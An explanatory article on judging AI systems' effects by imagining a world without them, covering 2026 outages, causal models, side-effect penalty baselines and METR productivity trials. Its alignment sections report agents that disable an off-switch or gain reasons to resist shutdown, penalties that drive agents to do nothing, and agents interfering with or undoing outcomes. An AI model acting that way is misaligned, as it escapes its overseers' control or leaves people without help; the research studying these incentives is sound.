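# Attributing outcomes to an AI system by imagining the world without it

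## What it means to take a system out of the world

Counterfactual attribution means crediting or blaming something for an outcome by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Doctors judge drugs this way, and courts use a version of it to decide who pays for an injury. Most claims that an AI system saved money, caught a disease or broke a network also rely on this comparison. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the system, so it has to be constructed, and there are several reasonable ways to do that, which can give very different results.

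A run of technology outages in November 2026 illustrates the problem. On 11 November, Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed around the world. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had trouble processing payments on the 16th, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, had outages on the 17th. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported for the Associated Press that the government and the companies saw no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures. Microsoft ruled out AI as the cause of its outage.

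The NSA's outage is harder to trace to AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed it on security patches for PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, and said some systems did "not come back up" after the patching. Multiple sources gave the same explanation in CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*, and Matishak (2026), in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*, reported three days of trouble on the agency's classified internal network. AI had helped to find the PHP flaws behind the previous month's alert, so it may have contributed indirectly to the outage. But while the outage was still going on, Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, wrote that it remained unknown whether AI or people had found the flaw in question.

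If the link between AI and the fix holds, we still have to say what "without AI" would mean here. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) begins its account in 2024 with a human developer, who was fixing a problem from an outside audit when he or she noticed the first signs of a fault that could corrupt a server's memory if a request hit its memory limit at the wrong moment. The security team suspected that an attacker might exploit the fault, but found no concrete way to do so and could not settle on a fix. Work stalled and restarted for months. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at Calif, a security firm auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, reported that the fault let an attacker run code on a server. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and Wiz, another security company, reported further routes of attack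 on 24 August. The fix became the top priority and shipped on 21 October. Greig's *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026) also dates the first serious attention to the outside review by AI companies.

Several different worlds could be called "without AI", and the week would have gone differently for the NSA's network in each. Without Calif's audit, almost nothing changes, because OpenAI's report arrived the same day. Without either, Wiz might have raised the alarm two weeks later. Without any AI-assisted audits, the fault would still exist, and a handful of developers would still know about it and be unable to agree what to do. The patch might have gone out quietly in an ordinary release a year later and made the NSA's machines fail then, or a criminal might have found the flaw first. If nobody had AI, attackers would lack it too, which would remove much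 of the reason for patching in a hurry.

### Counterfactuals, models and interventions

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "If Calif had not reported the flaw, the NSA's network would have stayed up." Judging such a statement requires a baseline, which is a specified alternative to compare with the actual world. The baseline includes whatever takes the missing system's place.

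A structural causal model turns this into something one can compute. It is a set of variables with an equation for each that gives its value in terms of the others. Here is a deliberately crude one for the outage. Let *C*, *O* and *W* equal 1 if Calif, OpenAI and Wiz report the fault, and 0 if they do not. Let *U* be 1 if the NSA installs an urgent patch, *F* be 1 if its machines are prone to fail after patching, and *D* be 1 if the network goes down. Then:

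*U* = max(*C*, *O*, *W*)

*D* = *U* × *F*

An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value, overriding whatever would normally determine it, and recomputes everything downstream. If *F* is 1 and we set *C* to 0, *U* is still 1 and the network still goes down. If we set all three reports to 0, the network stays up. That second result depends on the first equation, which assumes that an urgent patch can only come from one of the reports. If we added a term for the developers of 2024 finally settling on a fix, the network might go down anyway. The model makes these assumptions explicit, but whoever builds it has to supply them.

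Setting a variable to a value also differs from finding cases that already have that value. Hospitals without an AI tool for reading scans may be smaller or see different patients, so comparing them with hospitals that have one mixes the tool's effect with the effects of those differences. An intervention changes whether a given hospital has the tool and otherwise leaves the hospital as it is. In the standard notation, given in *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025), *Y*<sub>x</sub> is the value that the outcome *Y* would take if an intervention set *X* to *x*.

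### Three questions that sound like one

In an invented example, a radiologist working with an AI tool reads scans that contain 100 tumours and finds 90 of them. Without the tool, the radiologist would find 80.

The tool's average benefit is ten tumours in a hundred. This is an average treatment effect, E[*Y*<sub>1</sub>] − E[*Y*<sub>0</sub>], which is the average outcome if everyone gets the treatment minus the average if nobody does. A buyer or a regulator usually wants to know this number.

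A patient among the 90 may instead want to know whether the radiologist would have missed *this* tumour without the tool. Statisticians call the buyer's problem "effects of causes" and the patient's "causes of effects". *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) credits John Stuart Mill with recognising the difference in 1843, and argues that the two problems need different methods. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) illustrates them with the example of Ann, who has a headache and wonders whether aspirin will make it go away. She can learn how likely that is from a trial on other people. But if she has taken the aspirin and the headache has gone, she can't tell from the trial whether the aspirin did it, since headaches also go away by themselves.

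According to *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019), even the best possible evidence about a treatment's effects is generally not enough to determine the probability that it caused a given outcome. In the tumour example, the radiologist finds 90 tumours with the tool and would find 80 without it. If the tool never leads the radiologist astray, it accounts for 10 extra detections. But if it also makes the radiologist miss 10 tumours that an unaided reading would have caught, it must account for 20 extra detections to reach 90. A trial that records only the two detection rates cannot distinguish these cases, yet a patient whose tumour is found when the tool is used is twice as likely to owe the diagnosis to it in the second case. A cause in the population also need not be a cause in each individual. In an example from *Probability of Root Cause* (2026), diet is a cause of high blood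 pressure in the population but may not be a cause of it in a particular person.

Subtraction also doesn't show how much of the 90 belongs to the tool and how much to the radiologist. Removing the radiologist instead of the tool would give a second number, and the two numbers need not add up to 90. Online advertisers had the same problem when they gave all the credit for a sale to the last click before it. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) notes that some now use Shapley values instead, which spread the credit over everything that contributed. When the outcome is a harm, a share of responsibility also depends on what each party ought to have done, which subtraction doesn't show.

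People often confuse these questions, and the outage shows how. AI may well have increased the amount of emergency patching on average, but that leaves open whether AI made the difference to the NSA's bad week. Neither answer settles how much of the blame belongs to PHP's security team, whose long delay the PHP Foundation itself calls "a structural failure".

### How much to remove

The smallest thing one can remove is a single action. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) treats a run of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, as a structural causal model. It changes one step and has the agent redo every later decision. The agent's choices are partly random, so the same change can lead to different outcomes, and one has to run the altered version many times to see their spread. There is also more than one way to remove an action. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent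 Trajectories* (2026) lists deleting an event, replacing it and neutralising it as separate options. If the action was a misleading email, the three worlds might contain no email, an accurate email, or an email with nothing of substance. The recipient could behave differently in each.

One can also remove a running instance, which is one copy of a model working on one task. This often changes very little, because the operator may start another copy within seconds. A deployment is larger, such as one hospital's use of a tool. Without that deployment, the hospital can still buy a competitor's tool. Removing a model takes it away from every customer at once but leaves rival models in place, and the events of 11 August show how much that can matter. The largest removal is of the technology as a whole, which leaves no comparable system available to anyone.

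Measuring a small removal and multiplying does not show what would happen if a system were removed entirely. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, explains why, using social media as the example. Trials that ask people to quit social media tend to find modest effects on mental health (how modest is disputed), and sceptics conclude that social media cannot explain much of the decline among American teenagers. But a person who quits in a trial still has friends who use it, may miss out on whatever they arrange there, and lives among institutions that have adjusted to it. The critics of social media are making a claim about everybody joining, and the effects of that could be large even if the effects of one person leaving are small. Felton names widespread access to generative AI as another case that needs studying at the larger scale.

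Removing a system from one firm can also have a larger effect per firm than removing it from all of them. A firm that gives up AI coding tools while its rivals keep them might lose most of its customers, but if every firm gave them up, each might keep roughly the customers it has. Scaling up the single firm's loss would therefore overstate the technology's effect, at least on market share.

### Why the absent version is never clean

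Even after fixing the scope, we still have to specify what the world would look like without the system. In the invented hospital, the radiologist might have used older detection software if the AI tool were absent, which would raise the count from 80 to 86. Or the radiologist might have come to rely on the AI tool, so that an unaided reading now finds only 74.

| The world without the AI tool (invented figures) | Tumours found | Effect of the AI tool |
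|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone, skills intact | 80 | 10 |
| Radiologist with older software | 86 | 4 |
| Radiologist alone, after coming to rely on the tool | 74 | 16 |

The 90 tumours in the actual world are the same in every comparison. A hospital choosing between the AI tool and the older software needs the figure of 4, and a hospital planning for the day the tool goes down needs the figure of 16. But the 16 includes six tumours that the radiologist could have found unaided before the tool arrived. A vendor who advertised the 16 as a benefit would be counting the radiologist's loss of skill, which the tool caused, as part of that benefit.

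The difference between 10 and 16 reflects the difference between never having had a system and losing it. Felton makes the same distinction between never joining social media and quitting. In one of the paper's hypothetical trials, Alice has spent two years learning to compare herself with other people online, and three weeks away from social media may do little to change the habit. Past effects remain after their cause is gone. If every doctor and AI auditor vanished tomorrow, tumours already treated would remain treated and the PHP patches would still be in place, so anyone who imagines removing a system has to specify when it is removed.

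Institutions adapt to AI, as individuals do. PHP's security team now uses AI to check incoming reports and to group those that share a root cause. It needs the help partly because AI-assisted research has sent it far more reports than before, including over a hundred since July 2026 that were invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. If only the team lost access to AI, the reports would overwhelm it, but if everyone did, many of the extra reports would stop coming.

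Removing a system can also change how the remaining parts behave. Without the tool, the radiologist may slow down or a colleague may take a second look, so detection falls by less than it would if everyone carried on as usual. Similarly, if one step is deleted from an agent's run and the agent decides every later step afresh, it may do the missing work later. A small drop after removal therefore does not prove that the system was doing nothing. A backup that was ready to act can also keep the drop small, which is one reason it is hard to name the cause of a particular event.

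The effects of expectations about AI are even harder to remove. A hospital that expects AI to take over screening may train fewer radiologists before it has bought any tool. Organisations rush to install patches partly because they expect attackers to use AI to exploit flaws quickly. In such cases people are responding to a forecast of what AI will do, so removing any one system would not change the forecast or its consequences.

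### No line between the agent and its environment

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the root of these difficulties from the perspective of an agent trying to choose well. It contrasts Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to change. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the game is a function from button presses to pictures. Taking him out is easy to define because the function still gives a result when nobody presses any buttons. Emmy has no controller and is made of the same kind of parts as the rest of her environment, so there is no function with a separate input for Emmy that one could leave empty.

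Emmy has trouble even imagining that she acts differently. An agent choosing between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill may know itself well enough to work out which one it will take. The other choice then has probability zero, and the ordinary formula for what would follow from it divides zero by zero. An agent that reasons by logical proof can have a worse problem, because any statement of the form "if I take the ten, I get nothing" counts as true if the agent does not take the ten. Demski and Garrabrant construct an agent that proves such a statement about itself and therefore takes the five.

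Someone attributing an outcome from the outside avoids that trap, because they intervene to override the system's decision and don't have to deduce it. But they still have to say where the system ends, which is Emmy's problem again. If two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, whether Emmy controls one or both depends on where one draws the boundary. Likewise, if a hundred hospitals run one model and it overlooks a certain kind of tumour, removing one hospital's copy leaves the other ninety-nine copies overlooking the same kind.

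Even within a single hospital, it isn't obvious what counts as part of the system. The radiology tool might include the model, the marks it puts on the images, the alarm threshold the staff chose, and the order in which it sorts the day's scans. If the hospital hides the marks but keeps the tool's ordering, the radiologist still sees the most suspicious cases first thing in the morning, while fresh, so the tool still affects what the hospital would record as a reading without AI.

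## Choosing what stands in the absent system's place

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, faced the question of what to put in an absent system's place while trying to stop agents from breaking things. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, which a designer defines. If the designer rewards a robot only for carrying a box across a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path, the robot has no reason to go around it. Nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone, so some researchers tried a general rule that penalizes the agent for changing its surroundings. Calculating the penalty means comparing the actual world with another one, which someone has to specify for the program.

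Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the rule a general form. After each action the agent receives

*r*(*s*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>) − β · *d*(*s*<sub>t+1</sub>; *s*′<sub>t+1</sub>)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s*′ is the baseline state, *d* measures how far the actual state has moved from it, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalized. A sensible β still allows damage that the task requires. The reward for making an omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the reward for saving two seconds by walking through a vase does not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

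Relative reachability measures the distance between the actual state of the world and the baseline. For every possible state, it calculates how much harder that state is to reach from the actual state than from the baseline, then averages the losses. Breaking a vase produces a large distance because it puts every state with an intact vase out of reach.

### Three baselines and what they reward

The simplest baseline is the starting state, *s*′<sub>t</sub> = *s*<sub>0</sub>. It works well if only the agent changes the environment. Otherwise the agent is also penalised for changes it didn't cause, even the movement of a clock's hands, and it can reduce the penalty by preventing them. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, where a dish travels towards a hungry customer who will eat it at the end of the belt. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent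 does best by taking the dish off the belt before it reaches the customer. They call this behaviour interference.

The inaction baseline, *s*<sub>t</sub><sup>(0)</sup>, is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent incurs no penalty for letting it happen. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the designer rewards the agent for rescuing it. The agent lifts the vase off and collects its reward. The vase is broken in the baseline world, so the intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent keeps incurring a penalty for it. To end the penalty, the agent puts the vase back on the belt. This is called offsetting. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) points out that offsetting can do more damage as time goes on, because people may have made decisions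 that rely on a change the agent made long ago.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to get rid of offsetting. It keeps everything the agent has done so far and skips only the latest action, which gives the state *s*<sub>t</sub><sup>(t−1)</sup>. The agent pays for rescuing the vase once, at the moment it earns the reward. From then on the intact vase is part of the baseline, and breaking it would cost extra. Their penalty for taking action *a* in state *s* is

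Σ<sub>i</sub> | *Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, *a*) − *Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, ∅) |

where ∅ means doing nothing and *Q*<sub>i</sub> is the most reward the agent could go on to collect if it had some other goal *i*. The sum therefore measures how much the action changes what the agent could achieve later, in either direction. The other goals can be random, and in their experiments as few as five were enough.

Comparing an action with skipping only that action misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase *on* the belt, the vase is intact a moment later whether or not the agent acted. By the time it breaks, skipping the current action would no longer save it, so the breakage is part of the baseline. Turner and colleagues give a starker case, in which an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. With the discount rate from their experiments, disabling the switch at the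 first step gets a penalty of only 1, because an agent that skipped that step could still disable it at the next. A comparison with actually being shut down would give a penalty of 250.

The remedy is to simulate both branches forward. In one, the agent takes the action and then does nothing for a while, and in the other it does nothing from the outset. The vase then breaks in one branch but not the other, and the agent is penalized for the difference. This requires a world model good enough to predict both branches, and simulations long enough to include the effect.

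Turner and colleagues also observe that each baseline rests on an assumption about why the world is in good order. The starting-state baseline assumes that somebody arranged it that way before the agent arrived. The inaction baseline assumes that the processes already under way can be relied on, and the stepwise baseline assumes that people and processes will keep readjusting to whatever the agent does.

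### What happened in the gridworlds

In a revised version of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and distance measure in gridworlds, tiny environments made of squares. They trained a simple agent for 10,000 episodes per setting and averaged the results over 20 runs. A score of 1 meant the best behaviour, and 0 meant the behaviour the test was built to expose. The results below are for relative reachability in its usual form, which also slightly penalizes reversible changes.

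| Baseline | Sushi on the belt | Vase on the belt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the dish away from the customer | Rescues the vase |
| Inaction since the start | Leaves the dish alone | Rescues the vase, then puts it back |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the dish alone | Rescues the vase |

Both failures in the table scored 0. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 with the sushi and 0.98 with the vase, so the penalty caused the bad behaviour it was supposed to prevent. The penalty helped in a third test, where the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner where nobody can retrieve it. The agent without a penalty took that route and scored 0, while relative reachability scored close to 1 with all three baselines.

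The choice of distance measure can hide a bad baseline. When Krakovna and colleagues penalized only permanent losses, the inaction baseline no longer led to offsetting, because lifting a vase off a belt is reversible, so the agent had no penalty to offset.

Turner and colleagues found the same pattern in five gridworlds of their own. The starting-state version blocked a pallet on its way to a person, and the inaction version put a rescued vase back on the belt. The stepwise version that ran both branches forward passed all five tests.

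These experiments are good evidence about incentives. Krakovna and colleagues picked the best β for each penalty using a score that the agent never saw, so bad tuning can't explain the failures. The successes are less impressive because, in both studies, the agents that passed with the stepwise baseline had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing.

### An AI that never comes on

An agent that does nothing is still there. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, use a world in which the AI never comes on. The signal that starts it runs through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. Call the event *X* if the signal gets through and ¬*X* if the gas blocks it. They describe the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and one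 version of their penalty is

*R* = max<sub>w</sub> | P(*V*<sub>w</sub> | *X*) − P(*V*<sub>w</sub> | ¬*X*) |

where *V*<sub>w</sub> is one complete set of values for those facts. The AI pays for the largest gap between how likely any such set is when it comes on and how likely it is when it doesn't.

These are conditional probabilities. Conditioning on ¬*X* means keeping only the possible worlds in which the signal failed and seeing what else is true in them, much like comparing hospitals that already lack an AI tool with hospitals that have one. If a tool is usually off only during power cuts, conditioning attributes to the tool's absence the tumours that radiologists miss because of failing equipment. An intervention would instead switch off the tool and leave the power on.

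Armstrong and Levinstein need the gas because the standard formula can't condition on an event with no chance of happening. The gas also brings conditioning close to intervening, since a random flicker in it has no link to power cuts or anything else that affects the outcome. They mention in a footnote that someone interested in the AI's causal consequences might prefer a counterfactual, and say they use conditional probability for simplicity.

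If the signal failed, the builders would probably try again, and the world without the AI would soon contain it. The penalty needs another mechanism to rule this out. News that a working AI exists could also change the world, even if the AI did nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest sealing the AI in a box so that nobody outside can see whether it is running. Any visible effect then comes from its decisions rather than its existence.

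### Trouble with doing nothing

Doing nothing can be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving along a winding road, where letting go of the wheel at any moment means a crash. The crash would also spill the coffee, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, add that imagining inaction from the start doesn't help if the agent took over from a human driver in a moving car. A better baseline would be a policy of following the road, much as courts imagine proper conduct in place of a breach. But someone has to design such a policy for each task, which Lindner and colleagues regard as an open problem for tasks that need continuous control. Running the branches forward has a similar flaw. If the agent jumps, the simulation assumes it does nothing afterward, not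 even prepare to land, so the agent is penalized for a fall it would have avoided.

Sometimes an agent should undo the effects of its actions. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A stepwise penalty with both branches run forward counts the broken vase against the agent as soon as it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door and leaves it open. Under the inaction baseline the agent would close the door, but the same baseline leads an agent to put the rescued vase back on the belt.

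The two cases differ in the purpose of the task. The agent opened the door only to get to the shop, but it took the vase off the belt in order to keep it whole. None of the three baselines contains that information. Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent compares whole plans over a short window. It could then undo its own side effects within the window without having a reason to reverse changes from long ago.

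A further objection is that small differences grow in chaotic environments. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits and votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They don't want to call this a high impact, because many other small things could have swung the election. But an agent that compares one simulated future with another will find a large difference after almost any action. According to Lindner and colleagues, a designer then has to choose between a penalty so heavy that the agent never acts and one so light that it allows real damage.

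Lindner and colleagues propose comparing probabilities instead, averaged over every disturbance that doesn't come from the agent. Breakfast would hardly change Alice's chances, so the penalty for it would be small. But averaging hides differences between individual cases. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should leave the person alone in those cases and avoid breaking the vase itself in the other 90%, so it needs to know which kind of case it is in. In a simulator, one can find out by fixing the random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues see no clear way to do this outside one. The disagreement is again between average effects, such as the change in Alice's chances, and what would have happened in a single case, such as the vase.

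### Paying the agent to keep future tasks possible

The same 2020 paper tries to answer the door problem by changing what the agent gets paid for. Side effects matter, on this view, because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. So the agent earns an extra reward in proportion to

Σ<sub>i</sub> *F*(*i*) · E[γ<sup>n</sup>]

where *F*(*i*) is the probability that the next task will be *i*, *n* is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it, and γ is slightly less than 1. Breaking a vase makes *n* infinite for every task that needs the vase, and those terms drop to zero.

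By itself, this reward brings interference back, because the agent takes the sushi from the customer in case some future task involves it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore reintroduce a baseline, an imaginary second agent that has followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. Both agents attempt the future task, and the real one gets its reward only when both have finished. If *n*′ is the number of steps the imaginary agent needs, γ<sup>n</sup> becomes γ<sup>max(n, n′)</sup>. A task that would have become impossible anyway now earns nothing, so the agent has no reason to keep it possible. The comparison also runs from the start of the episode, when the vase in the house was safe, so the agent closes the door.

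In the gridworlds small enough to compute exactly, this method produced no interference and no side effects. Without the default policy, the agent took the sushi every time. An approximate version, which used a neural network to estimate the rewards, interfered in about 5% of sushi episodes and averaged 0.12 to 0.53 side effects per episode in three other environments. In the largest gridworld, which had three boxes and three coins, the exact method ran out of memory, and the approximate version averaged about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward.

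The method has drawbacks besides its memory use. The proof that it avoids interference applies only where nothing happens at random, and it takes the default policy as given. Measuring from the start also brings back the incentive to return the rescued vase to the belt. Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent for every moment the task stays done, so that it loses reward by undoing the task. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent rewarded this way may tolerate other damage to keep receiving the reward, that many tasks have no point at which they are done, and that the agent acquires a reason to resist being switched off.

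### Where the approach stands

The stepwise baseline has stayed in use longer than its rivals, although it does not solve their problems. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses it because it penalizes each action only once and does not penalize inaction. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply Turner's penalty to language-model agents, replacing the random goals with scores from several overseers.

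A newer objection, made in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), is that the penalties in Turner's method and the future-tasks method both protect the agent's own future options. An agent could leave a building usable for itself while locking somebody else out, and neither formula requires it to consider the effect on that person.

Penalties can still push agents into doing nothing. In *RLVP* (2026), training on a penalty with no reward for results reduced task success to zero in every run. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that do each other favours at work. Adding a penalty for harm led some agents to find safer ways to help, but others did nothing, in one case even though the favour was already safe.

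Researchers mostly look for language-model agents' side effects during testing, as *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) explains that its verifier checks for them in a separate pass over the finished run because nobody can list in advance every unrequested item an agent might put in a shopping cart. Many tests don't check for side effects at all. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports that its own automatic checks confirm only that the requested record exists, so an agent that also creates a second record passes. The paper points to other benchmarks that do check for unrequested changes. Such a check uses the starting state plus the requested change as its baseline, which is reasonable in a test where only the agent is at work. In a busy company database, the same check would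 attribute every colleague's edits to the agent.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the world without the agent its own rules of change, under which people carry on with their lives, rather than treating absence as something an agent does. An agent is detrimental if it does worse than that world. How bad the result is depends on how far it falls towards the value of a second world, one that bears no relation to what people want. If *V*<sup>∅</sup> is the value without the agent and *V*<sup>⊥</sup> the value of the unrelated world, a result *V* is catastrophic to degree η when *V* ≤ η*V*<sup>⊥</sup> + (1 − η)*V*<sup>∅</sup>. Breaking a vase lowers the value only slightly on this scale, while losing everything people have built takes it most of the way to *V*<sup>⊥</sup>.

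### Looking back with the same baselines

Attributing a past outcome doesn't involve training an agent, so the choice of baseline can't create an incentive to put a vase back on a conveyor belt. Each baseline's faults instead lead to mistakes in assigning credit and blame.

Using the starting state as the baseline gives a before-and-after comparison. If the hospital with the AI tool bought a better scanner in the same month, the tool gets credit for tumours found because of the scanner. The comparison also ignores improvements that would have happened anyway. In a toy example by Marklund and colleagues, the world without the agent is worth about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the state of things at deployment and 3.7 from later improvements by people. An agent that froze everything in place would appear harmless in a before-and-after comparison, even though it deprived people of almost half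 the value they would otherwise have had.

A baseline of inaction since the start gives the total effect of a deployment, which is usually what its owner wants to know, but it can hide what happened along the way. If an agent rescues a vase and later puts it back where it will break, its total effect on the vase is nil. A stepwise comparison with both branches run forward shows a rescue followed by a breakage, and the vase's owner would probably want to know about both.

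Stepwise inaction suits questions about a single decision, but its results can't be added together to judge the system as a whole. When an AI drives along the winding road, each turn of the wheel saves the passengers from a crash, so a drive with fifty bends counts as fifty rescues. If a human had kept driving, there would probably have been no crash to save them from. Adding up the rescues would overstate the benefit of any system that creates a danger and then manages it competently.

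An inactive system can also differ from an absent one. If the hospital's tool is running but marks nothing on a scan, the radiologist may take the lack of marks as an all-clear and look less carefully than if there were no tool. Comparing results with and without the tool's marks could then overstate its benefit, because part of that benefit would come from preventing a false reassurance that wouldn't exist without the tool.

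## Experiments that withhold the system

Researchers can keep a system from some people and record how they do, rather than imagine or simulate a world without it. But these people still live among the system's users, so the result does not describe such a world.

### Why random assignment gives an average

Suppose a programmer has a bug to fix. Let *Y*<sub>1</sub> be the hours the fix would take with an AI tool and *Y*<sub>0</sub> the hours it would take without one. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, and the tool's effect on this task is *Y*<sub>1</sub> − *Y*<sub>0</sub>. Nobody can observe both outcomes, because a programmer who has fixed the bug with the tool cannot then fix it for the first time without it.

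Comparing tasks that people chose to do with AI and tasks they chose to do without it doesn't get around this. Let *T* be 1 for tasks done with the tool and 0 for the others. The difference between the two observed averages is

E[*Y*<sub>1</sub> | *T* = 1] − E[*Y*<sub>0</sub> | *T* = 0] = E[*Y*<sub>1</sub> − *Y*<sub>0</sub> | *T* = 1] + (E[*Y*<sub>0</sub> | *T* = 1] − E[*Y*<sub>0</sub> | *T* = 0])

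The part in round brackets is the difference in how long the two sets of tasks would have taken without the tool. If programmers save the tool for hard bugs, that difference is large and the tool appears to slow them down even when it helps.

Tossing a coin to decide whether each task is done with the tool removes the problem. Hard bugs are then equally likely to land in either group, so the expected value of the bracket is zero. The tasks done with the tool are also a random sample of all the tasks in the experiment, so the remaining term is E[*Y*<sub>1</sub> − *Y*<sub>0</sub>], the average treatment effect. This average doesn't cover tasks that nobody entered in the experiment.

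### Developers who would not work without AI

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran its first trial with programmers between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. A second trial began that August with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and covered more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these estimates:

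| Trial | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimates suggest that the returning developers went from losing almost a fifth of their time to saving about as much, but both later intervals include zero. METR also considers the later data unreliable because some developers and tasks were missing. More developers than before refused to take part, since they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

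Developers hold back the tasks on which they expect AI to help most, and the most enthusiastic users don't take part at all, so the estimated speed-up is probably too small. If a developer holds back an issue that would take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI, that 90% saving is missing from the trial's data. Random assignment still gives a fair comparison, but only for the tasks that remain.

The argument assumes that developers know where AI helps them, but they have judged its effect poorly. Developers in the first trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average, according to METR's (2026) report on a later survey. Their expectations still seem somewhat informative. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the second trial and found a speed-up of 6% overall. The speed-up was 12% for tasks that developers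 had expected to finish at least an hour sooner with AI, and 5% for the rest.

TFD also roughly adjusted for the missing data. Assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that they resembled the ones AI had helped most, it estimated an overall speed-up of 20%. TFD describes this as only a heuristic. The estimate extrapolates from tasks that developers were willing to do by hand, so it can't show how much time AI saves on the tasks they refused to submit.

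METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks this probably added to the selection effect, although it attributes most of the problem to developers' higher expectations of AI. The cut also makes the two trials harder to compare, because both the pay and the tools changed between them.

There were smaller problems too. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if the draw ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, then struggled to say how long the original task had taken. Some also reported differences in the quality of the finished work or in the amount of testing and documentation, so the hours being compared were not always for equivalent work.

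METR proposed six approaches. Shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, might persuade more people to work without AI for a while. Giving everyone the same task would stop them from choosing which ones to submit. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also reduce the problem of withheld tasks, but it would deter even more of the keenest users and make an effect harder to detect. The remaining proposals were to study data from ordinary work, write better questionnaires and test how well agents complete tasks on their own.

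### Replacing the missing control group

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question.

The time AI saves on a task can differ from the value it adds, because AI changes which tasks people take on. A researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard that would have taken much longer by hand, but might not have built it at all without AI. Counting all of that saved time as a gain assumes that people without AI would do the same tasks more slowly.

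METR expects trials to become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI increases. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers get much of the benefit, and suggests that a future survey actually take away some respondents' access for a month.

Another option is to give everyone AI and vary which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers had eight hours of active working time to speed up a model-training script. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design doesn't require anyone to work without AI, and because the task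 is fixed, participants can't keep awkward tasks out of the study. But the figure measures one model's advantage over another on one task, and it can't be converted into the benefit of having AI at all.

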